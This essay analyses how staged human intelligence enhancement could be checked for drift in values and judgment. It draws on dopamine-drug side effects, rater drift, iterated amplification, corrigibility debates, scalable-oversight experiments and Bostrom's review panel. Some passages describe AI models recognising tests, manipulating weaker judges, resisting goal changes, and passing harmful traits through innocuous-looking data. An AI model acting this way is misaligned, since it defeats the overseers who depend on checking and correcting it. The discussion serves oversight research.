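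This works only if somebody recorded her estimate and her reasons before the step, not just her "no". A change in her answer can also have more than one cause, since a month on a tuberculosis ward would give her new facts and might change what she cares about. Values and judgment also need to be separated carefully, because judgment includes weighing other people's interests. Her judgment was poor if she forgot that detained patients have children, but the problem lies in her values if she remembered and didn't mind.

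A check should not penalise people for changing an opinion because of better information. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people because such people might abandon bad ideas sooner. A check that penalised every changed answer would favour people who had gained nothing from the step and people who had learned to hide what they now thought.

### Why IQ cannot stand in for judgment

The easiest check would be to repeat the IQ test that showed the step had worked. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason not to rely on it under the heading "More capable but not wiser" in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a collection of arguments that raising intelligence might make the danger from AI worse. Benson-Tilsen would like "intelligence" to include wisdom and good judgment, but expects enhancement to target IQ in practice, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. People would then gain wisdom only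 to the extent that it rises with IQ.

Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. The result would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Benson-Tilsen raises this as a doubt to examine and still favours enhancement, arguing in part that brainpower also helps with wisdom.

An IQ test consists of short problems with one right answer each, and the person taking it has no reason to want any particular answer to be right. In most important decisions, nobody marks which facts are relevant, the wrong answer may be flattering or profitable, and mistakes often harm other people.

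Even if IQ and judgment are linked, there would be many exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the two have a correlation of 0.3 and that raising IQ raises judgment to match. The ten-step example would increase IQ by 3.3 SD and judgment by 3.3 × 0.3, or about 1 SD. But IQ would account for only 9 per cent of the variation in judgment, so people with the same IQ would still differ in judgment almost as much as people in general do now. About one in seven people at an IQ of 150 would have worse judgment than today's average person. If something else causes the correlation, such as good schooling that improves both, the steps might not improve judgment at all.

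In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that the link is weak for at least one kind of judgment. He estimated that about 11 million people have a higher IQ than his own, which he took to be 145, and later lowered the figure to between 6 and 7 million. Almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about the danger, but he no longer finds that explanation plausible. He concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Enhancement might therefore leave humanity's main weakness in place while creating harder strategic problems.

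The inference is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody of average intelligence works on AI risk either. Supporting it would require comparing the rates for the two groups, which Wei Dai doesn't give. Some very able people have also considered the danger and think it exaggerated, or see nothing useful they could do. Treating that as incompetence assumes that Wei Dai is right about AI. Examiners who scored judgment this way would be measuring whether people agree with them.

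Benson-Tilsen called it a good question but still expected to conclude that raising intelligence is very valuable. Benson-Tilsen also thought it very valuable to find ways to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to give enhanced children a healthy intellectual environment. That is sensible, but it would complicate a check. If one group received both a step up in intelligence and exceptional teachers, examiners could not tell which had improved the group's judgment, and a later group without those teachers might do worse.

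Another reader wanted a "WQ" test, for wisdom, alongside the IQ test, but thought that gathering the data for it would take far too long. Benson-Tilsen is interested in working on how to measure wisdom. A staged programme would need at least a rough version of the test before its first step, because examiners can't later test people as they were at stage 0.

### How Parkinson's drugs changed what patients wanted

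People with Parkinson's disease lack dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain uses for movement, motivation and pleasure. Drugs called dopamine agonists mimic dopamine and help patients move. But some patients also begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, problems that doctors call impulse-control disorders.

Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires* describes a French patient, Jean-Michel, who was diagnosed with Parkinson's in 2017 and became addicted to online games in 2023. At worst, his account showed 500 payments a month of 50 to 100 euros each, and he lost his savings just as he reached retirement. A psychiatrist eventually linked the addiction to his medicine. Doctors had not thought Parkinson's patients prone to addiction. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives the usual description of them as cautious,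 punctual and rigid, with little impulsiveness.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010), the largest early study, covered 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and used raters who did not know which drugs each patient took. MDedge, a medical news site, had already reported from a congress that 17 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists had at least one of the four disorders, against 7 per cent of the others. For gambling alone, the figures were 3.5 and 1.6 per cent. The manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, so the researchers probably had no motive to exaggerate.

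A comparison at one moment can't prove that the drugs caused the disorders. But in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020), Binck, Pauly and colleagues found nearly the same difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 against 6.9 per cent. The disorders also became more common among users over two years. The behaviour usually stops when the patient takes less of the drug or none.

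The link took a long time to establish. Doctors first reported gambling in patients on dopamine treatment in 2000. GSK, which makes one of the drugs, noted the problem in an internal report in 2003, according to the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges*. The MHRA's *Dopamine agonists* (2007), a warning from Britain's medicines regulator, still described gambling and hypersexuality as possible "rare class effects". As late as 2014, Gendreau and Potenza's *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* tested a suggestion from other studies that treated patients had these problems no more often than the general public. Some British leaflets still gave a frequency below 1 in 100 until a BBC investigation, after which the regulator agreed to change the label to "common", according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and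 disorders in people with Parkinson’s*.

Part of the delay came from what researchers chose to measure. RxISK, a campaign site and so not neutral, counted about 26 later-stage trials of GSK's drug between 1992 and 2010 and found none designed to detect these disorders. The trials focused on movement, and nobody expected a treatment for stiffness and tremor to lead to patients losing their savings.

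Patients were also poor at spotting the cause. The Independent's *Doctors didn’t warn ‘deviant sexual behaviour’ was side effect* describes a woman who took a drug of this type for restless legs and needed years to connect it with her risky sexual behaviour. She said part of her had known all along that the behaviour was wrong. Her urges had changed but her principles apparently had not, so her case does not fit neatly under either changed values or worse judgment. A check that covers only principles would miss this kind of change.

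The result also depends heavily on how the disorders are measured. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (2016), Wang, Wei and Xiao found the disorders in 4 per cent of 217 patients in Shanghai, based on interviews and a specialist's confirmation of each case. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 47 per cent of 90 patients in southern Brazil, based on a short screening questionnaire. Drug doses and populations differ too, but nobody could set a tolerance on numbers that vary tenfold. The gap between users and non-users was much steadier in the American and Luxembourg studies, although their methods differed. Examiners should therefore also give every test to a similar group of unenhanced people and measure the gap between the two groups.

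None of this makes it likely that an IQ step would turn people into gamblers, because dopamine agonists act directly on the brain's reward system and a given method of enhancement might not. Valérie Mesnage, a neurologist quoted by Le Courrier du Vietnam, warns against demonising the drugs, but says that the drive they restore to patients can get out of control. An enhancement that made people more curious or more determined could carry a similar risk.

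### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether electrodes in the brain change a patient's personality. One side relies on the reports of changed character that Brennan discusses. Because of these reports, Brennan wants psychological support before and after any comparable enhancement, but accepts that feelings of inauthenticity might persist even with that support.

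Sceptics reply that a large ethical literature rests on relatively few first-hand studies and many single cases. Parkinson's disease itself alters mood and thinking. Doctors often reduce dopamine drugs after the operation, which has its own effects. Suddenly being able to move again after years of illness may also strain a person's marriage, even if their character hasn't changed. Patients with striking stories are also more likely to appear in journals than patients who felt fine afterward.

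The sceptics are right that such reports can't show how common the change is or what causes it, but that doesn't mean the patients are mistaken about themselves. The two sides are also partly discussing different things, because a person's sense of being herself and her values can change independently. To separate the effect of the stimulation from that of the illness, researchers need to give patients the same tests before surgery and years afterwards, and compare them with similar patients who stay on drugs. With some patients, they can also turn the stimulation down without saying when, which isn't possible with a gene edit.

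Brennan's own answer to the worry is that friends, advertising and social media already shape everyone's conduct, and that the better questions are how people want a device to influence them, whether it does so, and whether they can resist it when they want to. The last would be a good question for a checkpoint. An examiner who asks "Is there anything you now do that you have tried to stop?" might find a compulsive gambler who would answer every question about values as before.

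### Measures that stop working as ability rises

A test that works well at stage 0 can become useless by stage 5, most simply because scores reach the ceiling. If people average 15 out of 20 on a test of judgment before the first step, and everyone scores 19 or 20 after the fourth, the test can no longer separate good judgment from excellent judgment. It could also miss a decline, because a very able person may still solve easy problems while becoming more careless about hard ones. Examiners can write harder problems, but then they need someone who knows the answers.

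Questionnaire items can also change in meaning as intelligence rises. Agreeing that "I usually understand a problem better than the people around me" is a mild sign of arrogance in a person of average ability, but at stage 10 the statement may simply be true. The same goes for "Other people often fail to follow my reasoning". An arrogance score built from such items would rise with each step even if nobody became more arrogant. But if examiners dropped the items, they would miss anyone who did become more arrogant.

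Self-ratings have a further problem called response shift, in which people change the standard they rate themselves by. Suppose a man gives himself 7 out of 10 for listening to opposing arguments. After the step he listens more carefully, realises how shallow his listening used to be, and gives himself 6. Researchers sometimes ask people to rate their past selves again by their present standard. If he now gives his earlier self a 4, his score rises by two points instead of falling by one.

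That correction relies on memories, and if Agar is right, the step may have changed how people reconstruct them. A safer method is to have everyone rate the same written descriptions of imaginary people before and after the step. If a man rates an imaginary listener lower the second time, he has raised his standard, and examiners can adjust his rating of himself. Health researchers also use "response shift" for a change in which parts of life matter most to a patient. They see this change mainly as a problem because it makes health comparisons less clear, but it is one of the things examiners look for at a checkpoint.

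The examiners may change too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen tested this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas, then seven more typically about three weeks later. Six of the ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was a human idea based on a published paper, and it was the same in both rounds, though the researchers weren't warned that it would be repeated. They rated each idea on eight specific scales and one for overall quality, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

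The researchers' two overall ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 (plausible range 0.35 to 0.76) on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but this could easily be chance (P = 0.12). The importance people attached to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not change significantly. The study gives good evidence that raters are inconsistent but only a hint that their standards move in one direction, so its title claims somewhat more than the data support.

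When a checkpoint averages scores across a large group, random inconsistency largely cancels out, but a shared change of standard does not. Both are serious obstacles when assessing one person. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a single rater's score has to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before we can be confident that the rater's opinion has changed, so an examiner learns almost nothing from marking a volunteer two points lower than last time.

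Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune the AI system's choice of ideas. Its second set scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared when they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. Examiners at a checkpoint could copy this design by mixing unlabelled recordings of stage 0 interviews in with the new ones. If the new interviews score half a point higher than the old ones originally did, but the old ones now also score 0.4 points higher, then most of the apparent improvement comes from a change in how the examiners score. The recordings would need some disguise, since people at stage 5 may sound different enough for examiners to guess which recordings are old.

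### Passing a check by understanding it

Volunteers who want the next step have a reason to try to pass the check. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Each step would also make volunteers better at seeing what a test is for. AI models increasingly recognise when developers are testing them, which raises a similar doubt about whether their good behaviour in tests is typical. Even a volunteer who honestly believes her values are fine may think one question is badly worded and give the answer she knows the examiners want.

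Questionnaires are the easiest check to pass in this way. A volunteer may remember what she wrote at stage 0, and if not, she can work out what a decent person of average ability would write. Questionnaires are still worth using, because most people don't lie and direct questions reveal things people don't mention unprompted. *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling* counts only 94 suspected cases reported in Italy over about 17 years, and attributes the low number to good warnings. Under-reporting is a more likely explanation, given how many patients admit to gambling when an interviewer asks. Questions about specific acts, such as how much money a person bet last month, will reveal more than a question about whether she has changed.

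Family, old friends and colleagues can notice changes that the person herself has missed. The French agency ANSM advises doctors to involve the relatives of patients on dopamine drugs, because the disorders can develop gradually, at any dose and "without the patient being aware of it", according to VIDAL's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques*. But relatives get used to slow change, they may enjoy the income that a more able wife or son brings home, and a more persuasive person can talk them out of their concerns. Someone who no longer respects her old friends may also stop seeing them, and the examiners then lose the witnesses best placed to report the change. They should therefore choose the witnesses before the step and note which ones lose touch.

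Behaviour with real money, power or secrets is harder to fake than answers on a form. Jean-Michel's bank statements showed his addiction before any doctor recognised it. A programme could check whether volunteers repay loans, share credit for joint work, or keep a promise after it has become hard to keep and nobody seems to be looking. Volunteers could agree in advance to be observed without knowing when. But a clever and patient person can be honest about small sums for years while waiting for a large one, which is Millidge's worry about sociopaths. Returning a lost 100 euros also proves less about someone whose salary has tripled since the last check, because the money matters less to them.

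Prepared problems are the most direct test of judgment. Examiners can give a volunteer a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw, or a case file missing a crucial fact, and see whether she notices. Intelligence can substitute for judgment here too. A very able person who knows there is a flaw to find will find it, but she may still overlook the same flaw in a plan she has spent three years on. Some of the problems should therefore come from her own work, at a time when she has something to lose by admitting a mistake.

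Forecasting real events is the hardest of these problems to pass by guessing what examiners want. A common scoring method counts the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the difference between the result and the stated probability, and averages the squares over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. If 70 per cent of the events happen, someone who says 90 per cent each time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. Someone who knew nothing could get the same score by saying 50 per cent each time. Saying 70 per cent would have scored 0.21. A forecaster's best strategy is to report the probability she believes, so understanding the test doesn't help her cheat.

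The total can still mislead as ability rises. If a volunteer says 70 per cent at stage 0 and is right 60 per cent of the time, she scores 0.25. If she later says 99 per cent and is right 85 per cent of the time, her score improves to about 0.15, although her overconfidence has grown from 10 points to 14. Examiners also need to compare her confidence with her success rate. Forecasts can't test values, because someone may predict exactly how many people a plan will hurt and not care.

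## Letting each stage judge the next

Someone has to set the problems, mark the answers and decide whether a volunteer's new opinion is an insight or a mistake. A programme could give that job to unenhanced people or to people one step behind the volunteers. Unenhanced people still have the abilities and outlook the programme started from, but may be unable to follow what people at later stages are doing. People at the previous stage can follow it, but the steps they have taken may have changed them.

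### How far behind the judges would be

Each stage would be only slightly behind the one it judges. If each group in the ten-step example keeps the usual spread of IQ scores, neighbouring stages would largely overlap. A random member of the newer group would outscore a random member of the older one only 59 per cent of the time. The highest scorer among 50 people at the older stage would typically be about 29 points above the newer group's average.

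Unenhanced judges would fall further behind with every step, but they could be chosen for above-average intelligence. A country of 60 million people has roughly 26,000 with an IQ of 150 or more. A programme that started at an average IQ of 100 could therefore find unenhanced judges to match its typical volunteers even at stage 10.

A programme that started with people at an IQ of 145 would run out of unenhanced judges as intelligent as its participants. By stage 7, participants would average 180. If scores that high still followed the bell curve, about 400 people in the world would reach that level. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people somewhat beyond von Neumann, so the judges in their version of the plan would have to be either less intelligent than the people they assess or enhanced themselves.

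Much of the work at a checkpoint, such as reading bank statements or noting broken promises, doesn't need a matched judge. The hard case is a volunteer who defends an unusual decision with an argument the examiner can't follow. She may be right or she may have found a clever excuse, and the examiner can't tell which.

Both kinds of judge also have their own interests. People at the previous stage may be next in line for the step they are judging, or may resent being overtaken. Unenhanced people might reject a sound step out of envy, or approve a bad one because they want the medicines that enhanced researchers have promised them.

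### How iterated amplification works

AI developers have a similar problem, because they need to train systems on tasks that no person can do or mark. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, take the design of a city's transit system as an example. One person can't take in everything that bears on it, and anyone who waits to see how a design turns out gets new evidence only after ten years. Their solution, iterated amplification, builds up a supervisor gradually:

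1. Developers start with a weak AI agent, *X*, which answers questions at random.
2. A human expert takes a question that is too hard for *X*, splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of *X* and combines the answers.
3. Developers train *X* to predict the answers that this group of one human and several copies produces. A single copy then gives at once roughly the answer that the group needed time to reach.
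4. The human works with copies of the improved *X* on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

In the transit example, the human might ask one copy what each design costs, another which passengers it would serve badly, and a third what could go wrong. Each question can be split again. If every question has five parts, ten rounds of splitting produce nearly ten million small questions. If all goes well, the trained agent behaves roughly as an enormous team of copies of the human would, without going through the questions one by one.

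At the start the copies are useless, and *X* learns only the simple answers that the human can give alone. Once *X* has learned those, the human can use the copies to answer slightly harder questions. The group is always a little better than a single copy, so *X* has something to learn from it. The cooperation can be inefficient. Ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one are still enough to train on.

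To plan a good transit system, the human has to decide how much extra to spend to serve a poor district, and that decision shapes the group's answer. Nobody gives *X* a formula for this, but Christiano and colleagues hope it will learn such value judgments along with the ability to plan.

### What the toy experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial puzzles. In one, the agent saw a rule for reordering 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after the rule was applied many times. To find its position after 32 applications, the group first asked where it would be after 16, then where another 16 would take it from there. In another, the agent had to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

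Iterated amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These are good results for a first test, but they provide little evidence about values. No human took part, because a program written in advance did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people could split up real problems.

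The program could also get reliably true answers to certain basic questions about the puzzles, such as whether two points in the network were joined, and use them to reject a bad suggestion from one of the copies. Examiners at a checkpoint have no way to look up whether a person's values are still good.

Without such corrections, errors can grow quickly. If a copy is right 99 per cent of the time and the group needs two right answers from copies for each harder question, the group will be right 98 per cent of the time. If each new agent repeats its group's errors, accuracy falls to 73 per cent after five levels. The agents in the experiment avoided this, probably because they learned the regular rule behind the answers, which scattered mistakes didn't fit. Learning the rule might not correct a shift that affects a whole group of people in the same way, because the resulting errors would not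 be scattered.

### Where the parallel with people breaks

| Iterated amplification | Nearest equivalent in staged enhancement | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A weak agent that starts with no abilities | People at the current stage | People begin with values, habits and interests that nobody designed |
| Several copies of the agent | A panel from the current stage | People can't be copied, so the panel is small and its members disagree |
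| A human who takes part in every round | Unenhanced examiners | If each stage alone judges the next, unenhanced people drop out after the first step |
| Training the successor on the group's answers | An implant, a gene edit or a choice of embryo | The judges don't shape the change, and can only allow or refuse another |
| Thousands of corrections during training | One checkpoint per step | Nobody can retrain a brain that has turned out badly |

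At a checkpoint, the judges are slightly less capable than the people they examine, whereas in Christiano's scheme the group is slightly *more* capable than the agent it trains. A panel can make up some of this difference by working together. A dozen people at stage 4, with six months and full access to the records, should be able to understand most of what one person at stage 5 is doing. But the panel loses this advantage if the volunteers work together too.

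A panel of people at stage 4 would also have rivalries and conflicting preferences, and some of its members would be friends with the people they were judging. A group of copies avoids these problems because developers train every copy to do nothing except answer the question it receives.

The feature most worth copying is that a human has a role in every round. In the experiments, a trained model took over much of the splitting, but it was trained to predict the original coordinator's choices. A staged programme could similarly have unenhanced people ask the questions and people at the previous stage answer them.

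Suppose a volunteer at stage 9 wants to drop a safety rule in her laboratory and defends this with a proof that no unenhanced judge can follow. The judges could ask one person at stage 8 whether a particular line of the proof holds, ask another what would happen if its main assumption were false, and ask a third, who hasn't spoken to the other two, which people dropping the rule might harm. They would then weigh the answers themselves. Disagreement among the three would be a good reason to wait.

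This arrangement uses the previous stage's ability without letting that stage decide. It still fails if everyone at stage 8 shares a blind spot, because then all their answers will agree.

### Christiano's argument that small errors get repaired

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that errors need not build up. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people check whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it.

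Most agents would want their successors to share their preferences, so an agent with slightly distorted values would pass the distortion on, and the next agent might add more. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to have the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Christiano therefore expects small errors to shrink, and compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. Values may drift during amplification, but the agents will keep correcting the drift unless it becomes large enough to destroy their corrigibility.

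A calculation shows how much this would matter in the ten-step example. Suppose each step moves a group's values by 0.1 SD, always in the same direction:

| What people repair after each step | Divergence after ten steps | If the steps continued |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 SD | Grows without limit |
| Half of the latest change only | 0.5 SD | Grows without limit |
| A fifth of the total divergence | 0.36 SD | Levels off at 0.4 SD |
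| Half of the total divergence | 0.1 SD | Stays at 0.1 SD |

People who compare themselves only with the previous stage can slow the divergence but can't stop it. Even a weak pull back towards stage 0 does better in the long run than a strong pull back towards the previous stage. So repair requires people who know what stage 0 was like and people who are willing to move back towards it.

Christiano adds a condition that is awkward for humans. Some agents accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term values and expect correction to serve those values. He says even a slight difference in values would make such an agent and its overseer adversaries. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly argues that an AI agent that has only partly learned a goal in training often has a reason to avoid further changes to it. The paper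 proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept changes, but nobody can do this to a person.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published his objections to Christiano's scheme together with some of Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky doubted that a group inherits the good values of its members. Thousands of decent people who each follow a small written rule and pass a slip of paper to the next person might together carry out a calculation that none of them understands. If the calculation produces a design for something harmful, their decency won't prevent it, because none of them can see the harm.

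Yudkowsky's test case was an advanced method for training neural networks, which requires calculus. Christiano's agents would each work for at most a day, which in this example is long enough to learn algebra but not much more. Yudkowsky didn't see how they could invent the method together unless they were blindly running some larger program, and their good values would not carry over to that program.

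Christiano replied that bad goals come from particular pressures in how a system is built, as when developers reward it for whatever scores well. He would start with weak agents that are free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He also suggested settling the disagreement by experiment, using simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

He had described a very similar difficulty himself in *Capability amplification* (2019), posted as paulfchristiano, where he asks how people who have never studied calculus and work for one day each could write a good textbook on general relativity. No single person would ever understand the theory, yet together they would have to explain it correctly. He says this sounds like a hard problem. He calls such a barrier an obstruction, meaning a division of all possible agents into a lower and an upper set such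 that no amount of help lifts any agent in the lower set to the level of one in the upper.

Yudkowsky was also worried about the lack of an outside standard. The Go program AlphaGo could improve by learning from its own play because the rules of Go determine who has won. If a program can only judge moves by its own evaluations, repeating the process brings it closer to whatever those evaluations converge on, which may not be good play. Christiano accepted that his scheme can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He thought this was good enough because he expects humans to reach good answers if they think for long enough.

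Another objection is that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano proposed having a *smarter* agent inspect the weaker one, with access to its internal workings. He agreed that this was a hard problem and said that if it proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

### Whose premises hold for people

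Yudkowsky's objection about blind groups is much weaker against staged enhancement. The judges would be whole people with years to think, and they could learn calculus if they needed it. Yudkowsky said the difficulty would be smaller for a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. Some idea at stage 6 could still be beyond everyone at stage 5, but this seems unlikely when each step is five points and the groups overlap so much.

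He made another concession that bears on the size of a step. He said that how much safety is lost when an AI system imitates a good person imperfectly depends on the kind of imperfection. If the imitation were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less able, and everyone knew this for certain, he would consider it fairly safe. If it were merely good enough that no human could tell the difference, he would expect no protection against anything a human can't detect.

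The hope behind staged enhancement is that each step produces the same person, five points more able. Passing a checkpoint shows only that the examiners couldn't find anything wrong. The hope is reasonable mostly because of the shared brain architecture that Yudkowsky and Soares point to, which is probably why Yudkowsky is so pessimistic about amplifying AI agents but fairly relaxed about enhancing people.

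Christiano's point about pressures also favours people over AI systems. Developers adjust an AI system many thousands of times during training, and if they reward approval, each adjustment can make the system better at winning it. An implant or a gene edit doesn't adapt to the examiners in this way. Volunteers may try to impress the examiners, and a programme that keeps only the methods whose volunteers pass will favour methods that make people good at passing. But ten rounds of selection create much less pressure than thousands of training adjustments.

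Christiano's main premise, that the agents' basic aim is to follow the overseer's preferences, does not hold for people. People accept oversight for many reasons, including respect for the law, trust, habit and a wish to keep their jobs. Most would stop accepting it if they became convinced the overseers were badly wrong about something important. A volunteer whose values have changed will see an attempt to change them back as a mistake, and she may be able to argue the point better than the examiners can.

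That leaves staged enhancement without the mechanism that is supposed to prevent errors from adding up in AI systems. Its initial errors may be smaller, and people sometimes correct themselves. Someone who asks old friends for criticism, and acts on it even when it hurts, shows a little of the trait Christiano describes. Selecting volunteers for this trait would help.

Examiners should also test at every stage whether the volunteer is still willing to accept correction. They could refuse her something she wants, for reasons she disagrees with, and watch whether she appeals through the agreed procedure or looks for a way around it. A decline in this willingness from one stage to the next is more worrying than a change of the same size in most other values, because every later correction depends on it.

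Yudkowsky's warning about weak judges also applies to enhanced people. He expected that a system much smarter than its judges, and trained to win their approval, would learn to manipulate them, because humans "are not secure systems". The danger would be small at a gap of five points, but it grows with the gap, and nobody knows how large it would be at 80 or 90 points. This danger is the best reason not to rely on unenhanced judges alone at later stages.

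### Chains of AI models

Researchers have since tested parts of this dispute on AI models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments at OpenAI in which a weak model stood in for human supervisors. The researchers trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. The strong model did better than its supervisor because it already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak model's answers were enough to bring it out.

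The researchers also tried a chain, with two models of intermediate strength between the weakest and the strongest, in which each model trained the next. On chess puzzles, direct training brought little further improvement once the gap between supervisor and student was wide, but accuracy kept rising with the chain. The chain helped only a little on ordinary language tasks, and not at all in predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

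The chain therefore helped most on the task with the clearest right answers and did not help on the one closest to values. According to the researchers, a chain helps only where supervision gets worse as the gap widens, and on the preference task it did not get worse. The experiment used models from 2023 and measured how well they performed, not whether they kept the first supervisor's aims.

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied the same kind of chain in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), with a supervisor overseeing a stronger model that works against it. They had models play four games, including a debate and a search for flaws hidden in computer code. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. At a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight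 would succeed 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

They also calculated how many steps would give a chain the best chance, and found that more steps were not always better. For example, suppose examiners have a 60 per cent chance of judging a single 50-point jump correctly. With ten five-point steps, they have to be right ten times in a row. If each small check is right 97 per cent of the time, all ten will be right 74 per cent of the time, so the small steps are better. If each is right only 90 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 35 per cent and the single jump is better. The two routes are equal when each small check is right about 95 per cent of the time.

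These figures assume that there is something to catch at every step and that the checks succeed or fail independently. The games also set each model to beat its overseer, while most volunteers would have nothing to hide. So the success rates are not forecasts for people, but the arithmetic applies to any chain of judges. Cutting a step in half helps only if each check becomes considerably more reliable. If a check often misses problems for reasons unrelated to the size of the step, using it more often makes the programme more likely to miss one.

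*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chain can also fail when one model passes a trait to the next through data in which no reader could see anything wrong. The researchers gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke the required format, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Harmful tendencies also passed to the second model, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

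The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. It depends on both models starting with nearly the same internal settings, because copying one's output then makes the other more like it in every respect. Two people don't share a starting point in this way, and a step in ability doesn't consist of copying anyone's output, so there is no reason to think a person at stage 4 could pass on a trait through a list of numbers.

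People at one stage would still teach and advise people at the next, and they would pass on attitudes in ordinary ways that no one writes down. An examiner who finds the course materials harmless has therefore learned very little about what the students picked up. The experiment is a good reason to examine the people themselves at every stage, even when the process that produced them looks sound.

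### Bostrom's review panel for emulations

The closest published scheme for human minds is in chapter 12 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Institution design". Bostrom imagines an organisation of emulations that start with good, human-like motives. Its designers want to make the emulations more intelligent but fear that this could corrupt their motives.

Bostrom suggests giving each new enhancement to a small number of emulations first. A panel of emulations that have not received it then studies the effects, and the rest receive it only once the panel is satisfied. Emulations found to be corrupted get no more enhancements and no part in important decisions, at least until the organisation is capable enough to take them back safely. This way, the organisation can become more intelligent in small steps, each checked by members only slightly less able than the ones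 they are checking.

This is the basic loop of staged enhancement with the previous stage as judge. It includes the lead group that the TGN1412 trial lacked, and it deals with people who fail by excluding them from power. That is milder than anything one could do to a faulty AI system, but it would be a serious penalty for a human. A court would want better evidence than a panel's opinion that someone's values had changed, and a person at stage 6 might be very good at getting around the exclusion.

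The scheme relies on copying, which is impossible with living people. Operators can compare an enhanced emulation with an unenhanced copy. They can also store a copy from stage 0 and wake it whenever they want its opinion. Once the panel has approved a step and taken it too, that stored copy may be the only judge left with the original values.

A programme for living people has to keep its stage 0 by making sure that some people remain unenhanced and retain a say. If the method works on adults and the programme takes 50 years, many of the original judges could serve for much of that time. If each group has to grow up first and the programme takes 200 years, none of the original judges will live until it ends. Their successors would have the same range of ability, but their values would differ from the original judges' after two centuries of ordinary history.

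Unenhanced judges could also be persuaded to approve a bad step, and the people best able to explain a step would often be people who wanted it. Giving both panels a veto would reduce this risk, since a bad step would have to get past both judges who might not understand it and judges who might have changed in the same way. But it would also block more good steps. If each panel independently had a one in ten chance of wrongly refusing a sound step, one panel would approve all of ten sound steps 35 per cent of the time, and two panels would both do so 12 per cent of the time. The extra delays are probably worth accepting, because a wrong refusal causes a delay and a second examination, while a wrong approval changes 50 people permanently.

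## Detecting slow divergence across many steps

A panel can work honestly at every checkpoint, find only a small change each time, and still approve a programme that ends far from where it began. Whether the panel notices depends mostly on which earlier stages it compares each new stage with. If it uses only the previous stage, it would probably miss a slow change or dismiss it as chance. Comparing with stage 0 as well would almost certainly reveal the change by the tenth step, though perhaps not before the fifth or sixth.

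### How drift adds up

Suppose examiners measure how willing people are to mislead others for a good cause, and each step raises the group's average by 0.1 SD. After one step, the average enhanced person is more willing to mislead than 54 per cent of people at stage 0, a difference hardly anyone would notice. After ten steps, the divergence is 1 SD, and the average enhanced person is more willing than 84 per cent of them. A steady drift of *d* per step produces a divergence of *N* × *d* after *N* steps, unless people repair some of it.

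Drift might instead be up or down at random after each step. The movements then partly cancel, and the typical divergence after *N* steps is *d* × √*N*. With a random drift of 0.1 SD per step, a group is typically about 0.32 SD from where it started after ten steps, and it would take 100 steps to reach 1 SD.

A real programme would probably have both steady and random drift. If each step brings a steady 0.05 SD and a random 0.1 SD, each part contributes 0.2 SD after four steps. After ten, the steady part contributes 0.5 SD and the random part 0.32 SD. The longer a programme runs, the more its outcome depends on the steady drift, even if it is small at each step.

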